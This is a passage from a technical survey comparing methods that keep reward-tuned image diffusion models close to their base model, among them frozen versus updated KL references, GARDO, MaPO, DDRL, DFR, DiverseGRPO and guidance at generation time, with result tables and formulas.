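The earlier invented example, with plain images, glossy images and artefacts that the reward overrates, shows how easily a developer could miss this. Here β is 1 throughout.

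| Round | Plain | Artefacts | KL from the latest reference | KL from the base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.4% | 0.2% | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 74.3% | 3.3% | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 41.7% | 37.5% | 0.65 | 2.9 |
| 4 | 5.0% | 90.9% | 0.63 | 8.1 |
| 5 | 0.3% | 99.4% | 0.07 | 9.1 |

By the fifth round, almost every image is an artefact, but the divergence that the penalty measures has fallen back to 0.07, having never exceeded 0.65. A developer watching only the divergence would wrongly think training had settled down.

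Real training is less extreme because rounds usually end well before the optimum, and many methods update the reference gradually, as a running average of the tuned model's weights. Zhu and colleagues expect these differences to slow the build-up but not prevent it.

The formula also implies that if training reaches the optimum in every round, updating the reference doesn't change the relative proportions of two images with equal rewards. Their rewards cancel each time, so the images keep the base model's proportions. This weakens *GARDO*'s objection that a frozen reference keeps an image rare if the base model rarely makes it, even when it earns the same reward as a more common one. If updating helps a rare good image, the help must come from training that falls short of the optimum or from another part of the method.

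### GARDO's three changes

GARDO, short for "gated and adaptive regularization with diversity-aware optimization", starts from a version of GRPO that does not divide by the group's standard deviation. It changes which images the penalty covers, what the penalty compares them with, and how much each good image counts.

**Penalising only suspicious images.** GARDO compares the training reward with two other scores, the aesthetic score and ImageReward. For each score it computes an image's win rate, which is the share of the batch that the image beats. The image's uncertainty is

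$$U=\text{win rate on the training reward}-\text{average win rate on the other two}$$

An image that scores higher than 95% of the batch on text accuracy, but only 30% on the aesthetic score and 20% on ImageReward, has an uncertainty of 0.95 − 0.25 = 0.70, where 0.25 is the mean of the other two. The KL penalty applies to roughly the 10% of images with the highest uncertainty, and the model trains on the rest using reward alone.

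The share grows by a tenth when the batch's average uncertainty exceeds every value from the last 20 batches, and shrinks by a tenth when the average falls below all of them. This rule is odd because it mainly responds to ties on the training reward. Unless many images tie, win rates over a whole batch average about one half for any score, so the average uncertainty is close to zero. In practice the share stayed near 10%.

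The current model becomes the new reference when the KL divergence passes 0.0001 or after 100 training steps, whichever comes first. A run of 2,000 steps therefore resets the reference at least 19 times before it ends. After the first reset, the loss no longer compares the model with the original base model.

GARDO favours good images that differ from the rest of their group. It embeds each image with DINOv3, a general image-recognition network, and finds the distance to the most similar image in the group. If the image scored above the group's average, GARDO multiplies its advantage by that distance. An image with a near-duplicate at distance 0.05 then counts an eighth as much as an equally good one whose nearest neighbour is at 0.4. Below-average images keep their original negative advantage, so the model gains nothing by making strange, bad pictures.

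*GARDO* describes this as amplifying the advantage, but these distances are usually well below 1, so the formula as printed shrinks all positive advantages, especially those of near-duplicates. The formula also gives bad images more influence relative to good ones, which may explain some of its effect.

#### What each part contributes

The table shows results for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium as the changes are added one at a time. The model was tuned for 2,000 steps on objects or 600 steps on text. No run divides by the standard deviation.

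| Task and method | Task score | PickScore | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | 22.40 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| Objects, no penalty | 0.94 | 22.06 | 6.91 | 15.91 |
| Objects, gate and resets | 0.95 | 22.1 | 8.61 | 19.98 |
| Objects, all three changes | 0.95 | 22.34 | 9.27 | 24.95 |
| Text, no penalty | 0.92 | 22.05 | 8.32 | 19.37 |
| Text, gate and resets | 0.91 | 22.41 | 9.22 | 19.89 |
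| Text, all three changes | 0.92 | 22.41 | 9.75 | 21.60 |

On the object task, the gate and the resets together recovered 1.70 of the 2.79 HPSv3 points lost in unrestrained training. The diversity weighting recovered another 0.66 and accounted for just over half of the gain in diversity. These are good results for a GenEval score of 0.95. The plain penalty at β = 0.01 kept HPSv3 higher, but its GenEval score was much lower after the same number of steps.

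The tables don't separate the effect of the gate from that of the resets, or show whether it matters which images the gate selects. GARDO uses β = 0.04 on a tenth of the images, an average of 0.004 per image, which is less than half the weight of the plain penalty it is compared with. Some of GARDO's speed may therefore come from the weaker average penalty. A run with 0.004 on every image, or with 0.04 on a random tenth, would show how much the selection adds.

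Some of the held-out scores are not independent of the method either. GARDO uses ImageReward and the aesthetic score to select which images the penalty covers, and DINOv3 measures diversity both in training and in the final test. HPSv3 and PickScore are better evidence because GARDO doesn't use them. HPSv3 ended slightly below the base model's level on the object task and slightly above it on the text task.

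Extending the text run from 600 to 1,400 steps raised accuracy from 0.92 to 0.96 but lowered HPSv3 from 9.75 to 9.51 and diversity from 21.60 to 21.03. GenEval, which was not part of this run's reward, fell from 0.65 to 0.60, below the base model's 0.63. These declines are consistent with small steps adding up, although runs with a frozen reference can also decline over time.

When tested on counting beyond the training range, GARDO drew ten objects correctly 38% of the time, compared with 28% for GRPO without a penalty. For eleven objects, the rates were 18% and 15%. With DiffusionNFT in place of GRPO, GARDO reached a GenEval score of 0.95 in 400 steps and raised HPSv3 to 12.17, but diversity still fell by a third, from 21.84 to 14.57.

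#### Dependence on the other reward models

The gate works only if the other two scores penalise the flaw that the training reward misses. Neither reliably detected deformed objects in Hong and colleagues' test, so deformed objects that the detector accepts could pass the gate quite often.

A developer who has those scores could add them to the reward. *GARDO* tried this for text rendering, with weights of 0.8 for accuracy and 0.1 for each of the other two, and no penalty. Text accuracy rose much more slowly. This supports using the scores as a check rather than in the reward, although the comparison covers only how fast accuracy improved, not image quality. The paper's main stated limitation is that it needs extra reward models, particularly for video, where scoring takes more resources.

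### Updating the reference in DPO

Kang and colleagues also update the reference, but they limit how far it can move. They replace it with the current model every 16, 32 or 64 steps, and measure its drift by how much its denoising error on preferred images has risen. Once that rise exceeds a threshold δ, they keep the reference fixed for the rest of training.

The limit is essential because without it, denoising errors kept growing and the images broke down. More frequent updates made this worse. This fits the weakness of DPO described earlier, where the loss can fall while the model gets worse at denoising both images in a pair. Each update makes the degraded model the new reference, so the model has to add more error to widen the margin again.

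Kang and colleagues considered adding a second penalty to keep the tuned model close to the pretrained one. They restricted only the reference, because a penalty on the tuned model could stop it from exploring.

Their full method also gives more weight to the noisy early denoising steps, which set an image's layout. The table shows results for the parts separately, using Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the Pick-a-Pic test prompts. The scores for the untuned model and for training only on winners are from the earlier version of Kang and colleagues' paper.

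| Method | PickScore | HPSv2 | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 20.66 | 26.52 | −0.07 |
| Supervised training on winners only | 21.42 | 27.77 | 0.57 |
| DPO, frozen reference | 21.36 | 27.19 | 0.32 |
| DPO, frozen reference, early steps emphasised | 21.10 | 26.57 | 0.16 |
| DPO, reference returns to the pretrained model at the limit | 21.50 | 27.16 | 0.38 |
| DPO, reference stops at the limit | 21.88 | 27.63 | 0.58 |
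| Full method | 21.93 | 27.84 | 0.65 |

Most of the improvement comes from updating the reference. Emphasising the early steps made results worse with a frozen reference and slightly better with an updated one. Resetting the reference to the pretrained model whenever it reached the limit removed most of the benefit.

In the idealised analysis, updating the reference is equivalent to lowering β. The two had different effects in these experiments, where lowering β had reduced ImageReward. Kang and colleagues think that a fresh reference forces the model to change its predictions quickly, which would matter in a run of only 1,000 steps, but they don't isolate the cause.

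The threshold δ needs tuning. With the full method, the win rate against the untuned model, averaged over five scores, was 79% at δ = 0.005. It fell to 75% when δ was five times smaller and to 72% when it was five times larger. Both were still higher than the 69% for DPO with a frozen reference.

The results are weaker against supervised training on the winning images alone. Updating the reference brought DPO level with it by ImageReward but left DPO slightly behind by HPSv2. The full method beat supervised training in direct comparisons, with average win rates of 56% to 61% on three sets of prompts. On SDXL, where supervised training is a weaker option, the full method won 61% of comparisons with ordinary DPO.

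Another result suggests that the method learns people's preferences better. Kang and colleagues checked, for 5,000 held-out pairs, whether the tuned model's denoising error, relative to the reference, had improved more on the image people preferred. It had for 60% of pairs, compared with 48% for the released Diffusion-DPO model, which is no better than guessing. However, all the image comparisons use automatic scores and none measures diversity, so they can't show whether the extra drift narrowed the range of images.

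### Keeping both a moving and a frozen reference

Zhu and colleagues use two references at once. Their method, centred reward distillation, generates and scores about 24 images per prompt. It treats the drop in denoising error relative to a moving reference as the model's implied reward, much as DPO does. It then subtracts the group's average from both the real and the implied rewards, which cancels log Z, and trains the model to make the two match.

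The moving reference is a running average of the tuned model. If it follows the tuned model too closely, the two become almost identical and the implied rewards shrink towards zero, so Zhu and colleagues update it slowly and generate the training images with a separate copy that is updated faster.

The method adds a penalty on the squared difference between the velocities predicted by the tuned model and the frozen base model. To save time, it generates training images without classifier-free guidance. The base model is much weaker without guidance, so Zhu and colleagues use its guided predictions in the penalty. Without a reward, training would only teach the tuned model to produce guided results in a single pass.

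They also scale the penalty by each image's raw reward, which lies between 0 and 1:

$$\hat\beta(x)=r(x)\,\beta_{\text{frozen}}$$

An image that scores 1 gets the full penalty, while one that scores 0.2 gets a fifth of it, so the model can change more freely where it is failing. Zhu and colleagues see this as similar to GARDO's gate. This weighting needs no additional reward models, but it doesn't distinguish true successes from exploits and restrains both equally.

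The formula used for the rounds above shows why it makes sense to combine the two references. Suppose each round maximises reward minus two KL penalties, one towards the moving reference and one towards the base model. As training settles, the moving reference catches up with the tuned model, so the penalty towards it vanishes. The final model is then p_base(x)·exp(r(x)/β_frozen), rescaled to sum to 1. The moving reference therefore affects the course of training but not the final model. In the invented example, a frozen penalty with β = 0.5 would hold artefacts at 3.3% however many rounds followed. This calculation ignores the scaling by reward and the guidance, so it only roughly describes the actual method.

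#### The ablations

Zhu and colleagues tested the parts on text rendering with smaller groups of six images:

- A fast-moving reference raised the reward sooner, but the divergence from the base model became large and unstable. The model ended up writing plain text on flat backgrounds, which satisfies the text reward and ignores the rest of the scene.
- A weaker frozen penalty sped up learning, and a stronger one generally gave better-looking images.
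- Scaling the penalty by reward sped up learning with little visible loss of quality. The same change also reduced blank white backgrounds when they added it to DiffusionNFT.

The evidence for these results is training curves and sample images, without held-out scores for each variant, so the size of each effect is uncertain. The main comparison does have held-out scores. All models start from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium.

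| Task and method | Task score | Aesthetic | ImageReward | PickScore | HPSv2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | 5.39 | 0.87 | 22.34 | 0.279 |
| Objects, Flow-GRPO with KL penalty | 0.95 | 5.25 | 1.03 | 22.37 | 0.274 |
| Objects, DiffusionNFT | 0.92 | 5.30 | 0.63 | 22.07 | 0.253 |
| Objects, centred reward distillation | 0.93 | 5.44 | 0.98 | 22.48 | 0.284 |
| Text, Flow-GRPO with KL penalty | 0.92 | 5.32 | 0.95 | 22.44 | 0.282 |
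| Text, DiffusionNFT | 0.97 | 4.89 | −0.81 | 20.53 | 0.196 |
| Text, centred reward distillation | 0.92 | 5.33 | 0.87 | 22.40 | 0.281 |

DiffusionNFT, which uses a moving reference but no frozen one, seriously damaged quality on the text task, even though Zhu and colleagues used an early checkpoint to be fair to it. Both methods that keep a frozen reference stayed near the base model's quality. Centred reward distillation scored no better than Flow-GRPO on the text task, so its main advantage there is faster training. Zhu and colleagues report no measure of diversity and warn that continued training on a model's own images can reduce it.

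### Training without a reference

*Margin-aware Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models without Reference* presents MaPO, which trains on preference pairs without a reference model. MaPO is meant to address reference mismatch, where the preferred images differ greatly from those the reference model generates for the same prompts.

DPO rewards progress relative to the reference, so most of the loss can disappear before the model adopts the preferred style. Suppose a base model is 1,000 times as likely to draw a photograph as a cartoon, and the cartoon is preferred in every pair in the data. If tuning reduces that ratio to 100 to 1, DPO with β = 1 predicts a 91% chance that people prefer the cartoon. Most of the loss is then gone, even though the model still draws 100 photographs for each cartoon.

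This shows that mismatch can slow DPO down, but not that DPO must fail, since the loss keeps falling as the ratio shrinks further. The earlier experiment, where SDXL did not learn the cartoon style at any β from 50 to 2,500, is stronger evidence. It used only 1,000 pairs, so more data or longer training might have helped.

#### How the loss works

Let ℓ^w and ℓ^l be the model's denoising errors on the preferred and rejected images. MaPO first converts each error to a score:

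$$\varphi(\ell)=\left(\frac{\ell}{e^{\ell}-1}\right)^{s}$$

The score is close to 1 for a tiny error and falls towards 0 as the error grows. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\ell^w-\frac1s\log\operatorname{sigmoid}\big(\varphi(\ell^w)-\varphi(\ell^l)\big)$$

The first term is ordinary supervised training on the preferred image. The second favours a lower error on the preferred image than on the rejected one. (The paper writes β for the constant s, but it is not the weight on a penalty for drift.)

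Because the score can't go below zero, the model soon gains little by getting worse at the rejected image. With s = 10, raising that image's error from 0.2 to 0.4 lowers its score from 0.36 to 0.13, and doubling the error again lowers the score to 0.01. In DPO, by contrast, the margin can grow without limit.

#### Tasks and results

The tests used SDXL on five tasks, ranked by the mismatch between SDXL's images and the training images for the same prompts. Mismatch was smallest for general preferences, followed by depicting a particular culture, avoiding unsafe images and drawing cartoons. It was largest for personalisation, which means learning one specific object, such as a particular dog, from a few photographs.

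Two vision-language models judged the results for culture, safety and cartoons. MaPO was about level with DPO on culture, clearly ahead on safety and furthest ahead on cartoons, as expected from the argument about mismatch. The same two models had helped select the training images, so their judgements may have favoured whichever method reproduced those images most closely.

The results for personalisation don't show much harm from keeping a reference, though this should be the hardest case for a method that has one. Direct consistency optimisation, a specialised method that keeps a reference, scored 89.12 for likeness to the object, against 89.51 for MaPO, which has no reference. MaPO had a larger lead in following the prompt, at 73.60 against 70.45. Personalisation evidently doesn't need a reference, but a well-designed method can work with one.

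For general preferences, MaPO raised the aesthetic score from 6.03 to 6.34, while DPO left it unchanged, and the two were nearly equal on HPSv2.1 and PickScore. In an outside test on the same prompts, Kang and colleagues found that the public MaPO model beat DPO on the aesthetic score but had a lower PickScore (22.34 against 22.72) and ImageReward (0.84 against 0.95). The earlier version of *Margin-aware Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models without Reference*, however, reports that users' votes on a public site for comparing images anonymously placed MaPO 7th of 25 models in June 2024, with SDXL 18th and Diffusion-DPO 20th.

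Dropping the reference cut training time by 14.5% and peak memory by 17.5%, and let each GPU process four times as many images at once. The memory saving would be smaller with low-rank adapters.

#### What limits drift

The supervised term stops the model from getting much worse at generating the preferred images, and the bounded score removes the reward for continuing to get worse at the rejected ones. Both limits apply only to images in the dataset. For a prompt unlike any in the data, only the learning rate and the length of training keep the model close to the base.

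The supervised term also pulls the model towards the preferred images, whether or not they are good. Training SDXL on the Pick-a-Pic winners alone lowered the aesthetic score from 6.03 to 5.95, so data quality matters more without a reference.

A learned style can also override the prompt. After MaPO training on cartoons, a model drew a cartoon even when the prompt asked for dramatic lighting and cinematic composition. The researchers count this as a success, which it is if the developer wants a model that only draws cartoons, but in a general-purpose model it would be a loss of prompt fidelity. They also warn that the method makes it easier and cheaper to strip a model's safeguards.

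### When each choice has support

A frozen base model is the best-supported reference to start with for reinforcement learning on a narrow reward, such as counting objects or spelling words. These rewards don't measure most of what makes an image good, and Flow-GRPO reached high scores on both tasks with a frozen reference. The main drawback is longer training.

Updating the reference makes sense when a run has stalled but its held-out scores are still good. The evidence favours also limiting drift from the original model, either by capping how far the reference can move, as in DPO with updates, or by adding a second penalty for diverging from the frozen original, as in centred reward distillation. GARDO shows that a run can do well for 2,000 steps without such a limit, but the method needs other reward models to catch exploits, and nothing in its loss would stop slow drift in a longer run.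 Measuring divergence from the original model every few hundred steps would reveal that drift with little overhead.

Dropping the reference suits a developer who wants a specialised model, has clean examples of the target and doesn't mind losing some of the base model's range. The evidence is mixed on whether it suits tuning for general preferences. Reinforcement learning can also work without the KL penalty, as in GRPO-Guard, but the developer then needs other ways to limit the updates.

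Nobody has yet trained the same model with a frozen and an updated reference until both reached the same reward, then compared diversity and human ratings. Without this comparison, we can't rule out that updating the reference mostly gets the model to the same result sooner.

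## What else keeps a tuned model close to its base?

The KL penalty in Flow-GRPO, by Liu and colleagues, compares the tuned and base networks at every denoising step, on noisy images that the tuned model has produced. Other methods compare them on different images, measure distance in another way, or treat early and late steps differently. Some limit the size of each update or restrain the finished model while it generates images, without penalising distance from the base model.

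### Anchoring to data

An older method is to keep training on ordinary captioned images while raising the reward, as Xu and colleagues did in 2023 when they tuned Stable Diffusion on ImageReward. The ordinary training loss measures, up to a constant, the forward KL divergence from the data to the model, so adding it to the reward amounts to a forward KL penalty.

Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Data-regularized Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models at Scale*, turned this idea into a reinforcement learning method, DDRL. They argue that the standard penalty becomes unreliable as the tuned model drifts, which is when the developer needs it, because the model's half-finished images look less and less like what the base model saw in pretraining, and the base model's predictions on them are a poor guide. In one of their video runs with a strong penalty (β = 0.1), the KL divergence levelled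 off midway through training, but later checkpoints still produced noisy textures.

#### Why forward KL punishes missing kinds of image

Because forward KL averages over the data, a kind of image still counts after the model has stopped making it. Under reverse KL, it drops out of the average. Suppose half the images in a dataset are portraits and half are landscapes:

| Portraits among the model's images | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
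|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| 0.1% | 2.76 | 0.69 |
| None | infinite | 0.69 |

Reverse KL never exceeds 0.69 here, so a large enough reward can outweigh the penalty for losing portraits altogether. No finite reward can do that under forward KL. The survey by Liu, He and Li accordingly describes DDRL's penalty as a guard against forgetting common patterns in the data.

The weakness of forward KL is that it does little to keep out rare artefacts, as the invented example with plain, glossy and flawed images showed. It also leads to a different best model from the usual one. Ye and colleagues correct this by transforming the reward. They maximise

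$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\Big[-e^{-(r(x)-r_0)/\beta}\Big]-\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{data}}\,\|\,p)$$

where r_0 is a constant that acts as an average reward. Setting the derivative with respect to p(x) to zero gives p_data(x)/p(x) = exp(−(r(x) − r_0)/β), and therefore

$$p(x)=p_{\text{data}}(x)\,e^{(r(x)-r_0)/\beta}$$

DDRL has the same solution as the standard penalty, except that the data replaces the reference model. If the dataset consists of images generated by the base model, the two solutions are identical, so in theory DDRL allows as many artefacts as the standard penalty.

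Ye and colleagues left the transformation out of the algorithm they ran, to keep its rewards comparable with those of other methods, so the proof doesn't cover that algorithm. Without the transformation, the best model is the ordinary forward KL one, which can still produce rare artefacts. If DDRL keeps artefacts out in practice, a more likely reason is that continued training on clean examples keeps the network's denoising accurate.

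#### How DDRL trains

1. Draw a prompt and a matching example from the dataset.
2. Generate a group of outputs for the prompt, score them, and compute each one's advantage over the group.
3. At selected denoising steps, add noise to the dataset example and measure how well the network removes it.
4. Update the weights to lower that error and to make the steps behind high-scoring outputs more probable.

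The training loop needs no reference network, which saves memory. The dataset can be real or generated in advance.

#### Tests on video

The main tests used two versions of Cosmos2.5, a video model from NVIDIA, with 2 billion and 14 billion parameters. Ye and colleagues tried β values from 0.001 to 0.1 for Flow-GRPO and chose 0.01, which they also used for DDRL. They stopped every run at 128 iterations because Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO (run without a penalty) had both become worse than the base model by iteration 256. Fifteen people then compared pairs of videos without knowing which method had made them.

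The table gives results for the smaller model with VideoAlign, a learned score for video quality and match with the prompt. A vote margin of −10 means the method's share of wins against DDRL was 10 percentage points below DDRL's.

| Method | Reward, video from text | Vote margin | Reward, video from an image | Vote margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 0.408 | −22.9 | 0.079 | −4.2 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.715 | −10.5 | 0.254 | −6.4 |
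| Flow-GRPO | 0.408 | −6.7 | 0.069 | −13.0 |
| DDRL | 0.604 | – | 0.177 | – |

DanceGRPO reached the highest reward, but voters preferred DDRL in all eight combinations of model size, reward and type of video. The margins were smaller with the larger model. On text-to-video, DanceGRPO's score for matching the prompt fell from 1.69 to 1.50, while DDRL's rose to 1.76. This evidence is unusually strong for the field because it includes about 9,600 comparisons and the researchers had tuned the KL penalty. However, about half the voters were the paper's own authors, who may have recognised their method's style.

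#### Tests on images

Ye and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to render text, using the base model's own pictures as the dataset. Many of those pictures misspelled the requested words, but they still showed what ordinary backgrounds look like.

| Method | Text accuracy | Vote margin against DDRL | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 0.566 | – | 0.865 | 1.13 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.846 | −53.0 | 0.837 | 0.80 |
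| Flow-GRPO | 0.845 | −22.1 | 0.855 | 1.03 |
| DDRL | 0.823 | – | 0.865 | 1.14 |

DDRL kept both held-out scores at the base model's level, while the other methods simplified the scenes and filled them with large, centred captions. DDRL stopped at a slightly lower accuracy, which may explain a little of its advantage. The held-out scores rate one image at a time and so can't detect repetition, though Ye and colleagues take them as a sign that diversity survived.

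Developers using any method can also monitor tuning by measuring the ordinary denoising loss on a fixed set of images. In these experiments, when a tuned model's loss had risen by more than 10%, most of its outputs showed reward hacking.

DDRL's first version computed the denoising loss at every trained step, which doubled the number of network evaluations. Computing it once per generated video, at a random noise level, removed most of the extra evaluations. The text-to-video reward held up after this change (0.636 against 0.627), but the image-to-video reward fell from 0.180 to 0.143. Ye and colleagues nevertheless call the new version equally effective.

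### Comparing finished images

A step penalty rises when tuning changes which noise leads to which picture, even if the overall mix of pictures stays the same. *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (Passaro, Lee and colleagues, 2026) keeps that penalty and adds a second one on the finished images. Its method, DFR, can use several measures of distance between two collections of images.

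The version they prefer uses maximum mean discrepancy, which needs only distances between pairs of images. It gives each image x the extra reward

$$b(x)=\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim p}\,[d(x,x')]-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_{\text{ref}}}\,[d(x,y)]$$

where d is a power of the ordinary distance between the images' latent codes. The first term favours images that differ from the tuned model's other outputs. The second penalises images that lie far from the base model's outputs.

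Suppose images lie on a line, and the base model makes half its images at 0 and half at 10. If the tuned model makes 90% at 0 and 10% at 10, an image at 0 is on average 1 away from the tuned model's images and 5 away from the base model's, so its extra reward is 1 − 5 = −4. An image at 10 gets 9 − 5 = +4. Once the tuned model returns to half and half, both rewards are zero.

An artefact at 30 would also get +4 in the unbalanced case, since its average distances are 29 and 25. The extra reward therefore restores lost variety, but artefacts can earn it too, so DFR still relies on the task reward and the KL penalty to keep them out.

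Passaro and colleagues also tried the Fréchet distance, which compares the average and spread of image features, and a DreamSim version that rewards only differences within a group. They add each extra reward to the image's advantage. The method doesn't need gradients through the distance measure, so it works with rewards such as object counts.

#### A test against a tuned penalty

Their experiment shows whether the new method beats a KL penalty of well-chosen strength, a question most papers on alternatives leave open. They tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with RAM, a method that reached a GenEval score of 0.95 at least 40 times faster than Flow-GRPO. They tried four or five penalty strengths on each task, ran every setting with three seeds, and compared the first checkpoints to reach the same reward. RAM's β is on a different scale from GRPO's, so the values don't correspond.

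The table compares DFR with the strongest KL penalty that reached each threshold on all three seeds. FID measures distance from the base model's images, and DreamSim measures variety among images from the same prompt.

| Method | FID, objects at 0.96 | DreamSim, objects | FID, text at 0.96 | DreamSim, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | 0.302 | – | 0.258 |
| KL penalty only | 119.9 | 0.174 | 136.8 | 0.192 |
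| DFR, mean discrepancy | 110.8 | 0.196 | 124.9 | 0.197 |
| DFR, Fréchet distance | 112.0 | 0.193 | 121.5 | 0.213 |
| DFR, DreamSim | 114.5 | 0.225 | 136.1 | 0.224 |

Every version improved on the KL penalty alone in drift, diversity or both. The DreamSim version recovered about 40% of the diversity that the KL-only run had lost on objects, and nearly half of what it had lost on text.

The sweep also shows that the useful range of a KL penalty can be narrow. On objects, raising β from 1 to 3 increased diversity at a score of 0.95 from 0.163 to 0.184, but at β = 4 training stalled at a score of 0.94. A developer who wants still more diversity at the full reward has to change something other than β.

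DFR adds 3–9% to the time per training step. Its strength needs tuning together with β, and it preserves the base model's biases along with its variety. ImageReward and PickScore scores stayed close to those of the KL-only runs, but the study has no human ratings.

*Preserving Pretrained CFG Structure in RL for Diffusion Models* (2026) argues that limiting drift is not enough and that some directions of change are worth protecting. One is the change that classifier-free guidance makes to a prediction. In the untuned model Z-Image, guidance at a scale of 5 raises the GenEval score from 0.258 to 0.667, so a model that learns this change during tuning has drifted from its base in a useful way. The paper's method steers updates towards this change, whereas a plain KL penalty would discourage it like any other drift.

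### Concentrating on the early steps

*GARDO* penalises only about 10% of images. In *DiverseGRPO*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025; not the Flow-GRPO team) instead choose which denoising steps to penalise. To find out when in denoising variety arises, they let images share the first steps and then continue separately. The more steps the images shared, the more alike they were, and the first third of the steps accounted for about 66% of the change in diversity.

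The standard penalty is weakest during those steps, because it divides by the variance of the fresh noise. DiverseGRPO drops the division and applies the penalty only to the first K steps:

$$\mathcal{L}_t=\tfrac12\,\|\mu_\theta-\mu_{\text{ref}}\|^2\ \text{ for the first }K\text{ steps},\qquad 0\ \text{ afterwards}$$

The main runs used K = 4, out of 10 steps for Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 6 for FLUX. For two Gaussians with the same variance, the squared difference in means is also the squared Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other.

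*DiverseGRPO* describes this as a stronger early constraint, but that depends on its weight. With ten equal steps and Flow-GRPO's usual noise level, the new formula gives less than half the KL value at t = 0.9 for the same difference in predictions. Whatever the weight, it penalises a given change in velocity equally at each of the four early steps and not at all after them, which leaves the model free to alter fine detail.

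#### A reward for rare kinds of image

DiverseGRPO also changes the reward. It measures the DreamSim distance between every pair of images in a group, sorts the images into clusters, and gives each image a bonus of

$$0.7\sqrt{N/n_k}$$

where N is the number of images in the group and n_k the number in the image's cluster. In a group of 24, an image from a cluster of 20 gets 0.77 and an image from a cluster of 4 gets 1.71.

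A simple model of training shows why a bonus of this form can prevent collapse. Suppose the share of each kind of image grows in proportion to how far its reward exceeds the average. With fixed rewards, even a slightly better kind eventually replaces all the others. With the bonus, a kind's reward rises as it becomes rarer, so the shares can settle. If one of two kinds scores 0.5 higher on quality, they settle at about 72% and 28%.

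The bonus doesn't depend on quality, so a small cluster of artefacts receives it too. GARDO avoids this by applying its diversity weight only to images with above-average rewards. The bonus may also be too large relative to the quality score. The PickScores in the paper's results lie between 0.84 and 0.89, so a bonus gap of 0.94 would outweigh any difference in quality unless the code rescales one of the two.

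#### Results and ablation

| Model and reward | DreamSim, Flow-GRPO | DreamSim, DiverseGRPO | FID from base, Flow-GRPO | FID from base, DiverseGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, PickScore | 0.128 | 0.152 | 56.2 | 43.1 |
| FLUX.1-dev, PickScore | 0.138 | 0.158 | 68.7 | 62.5 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, HPSv3 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 34.0 | 29.8 |

Diversity rose by 14–19% and the quality scores were equal or slightly higher. FID also improved, and it is a more independent check than DreamSim, which is part of the training bonus.

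The ablation in *DiverseGRPO* plots quality against diversity for each part of the method. The early-step penalty alone preserved some diversity, and adding the cluster bonus preserved considerably more. Increasing the bonus weight also helped, although late in training a weight of 5 was little better than 3. Extending the penalty to more steps brought small gains but required more computation. In one run, a rare side view of an elephant appeared at step 720, and the bonus kept such views in the model's output for the rest of training.

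The Flow-GRPO baseline had no KL penalty, because the penalty slowed its improvement too much for a comparison at equal quality. These results therefore don't show that DiverseGRPO is better than a well-chosen penalty. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* did compare DiverseGRPO with a penalty, though at only one strength, and DiverseGRPO kept slightly more diversity.

### Restraining the model at generation time

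Early steps also matter most in Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024), in *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, but their method leaves training unchanged. Annealed Importance Guidance combines the base and tuned models while an image takes shape. At each step the sampler uses

$$f(x_t,t)=\gamma(t)\,f_{\text{base}}(x_t,t)+(1-\gamma(t))\,f_{\text{tuned}}(x_t,t)$$

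where f is a network's prediction. The schedule γ is 1 at the start, when the image is pure noise, and falls steadily to 0 at the end. The base model therefore determines most of the layout and the tuned model most of the finish. With γ(t) = t/T, for example, the two have equal influence halfway through.

The formula comes from a weighted geometric average of the two models' probabilities at each noise level. The distribution of finished images doesn't follow an equally simple formula, because the sampler uses a different average at every step.

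A simpler option is to scale down a low-rank adapter after training, so that the model uses the base weights plus α′ times the learned change. Jena and colleagues show that, near a well-behaved optimum, this is equivalent to training with a quadratic penalty on the change in weights. A penalty weight of 1 corresponds to α′ = 0.5. However, the scaling restrains every denoising step equally.

#### The measured trade-off

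Jena and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 and SDXL by backpropagating through PickScore or HPSv2. For comparison, they trained models with eight KL weights from 0.1 to 50, and each run took 32 GPU-hours. The best weight depended heavily on the model. SDXL gave good images at a weight of 10, but Stable Diffusion 1.4 broke down at that weight and needed 0.1.

They then made 50 images for each of 40 prompts and compared their range with the base model's, using FID, recall and a measure of their own. FID treats any change of style as a departure from the base model, even if the tuned images are equally varied. The new measure, spectral distance, compares only how widely the image features spread. If λ_i and λ′_i are the variances of the two sets of images along their main directions, from largest to smallest, it is

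$$\sum_i(\lambda_i-\lambda'_i)^2$$

Moving or rotating the whole set leaves this unchanged.

Jena and colleagues plotted reward against diversity for each method at many settings. At a given reward, Annealed Importance Guidance preserved more of the base model's diversity than the KL penalty or adapter scaling did, for both image models. Adapter scaling was competitive on FID but had lower recall. In a study with 36 participants and more than 1,500 votes, people preferred images from Annealed Importance Guidance to those from a model tuned without any restraint, for both diversity and quality, and the images matched the prompts no less closely. The study did not compare the method with a KL penalty.

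The KL comparison also has a weakness, because training passed gradients for both the penalty and the reward only through the last denoising step. The penalty therefore never acted directly on the early steps that determine layout. The KL penalty in GRPO covers every trained step and might have done better.

This method lets the developer adjust the trade-off without retraining, even for individual users. But any step that mixes the two models needs a prediction from each, which can nearly double generation time. A developer could avoid most of the extra time by switching abruptly from the base model to the tuned one partway through generation.

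The method probably suits preference scores better than rewards for counting or arranging objects. Counting and arrangement depend on the layout, so using the base model for the early steps could undo what the tuned model learned. The method also can't repair damaged texture, because the tuned model runs the final steps.

### Limiting each update

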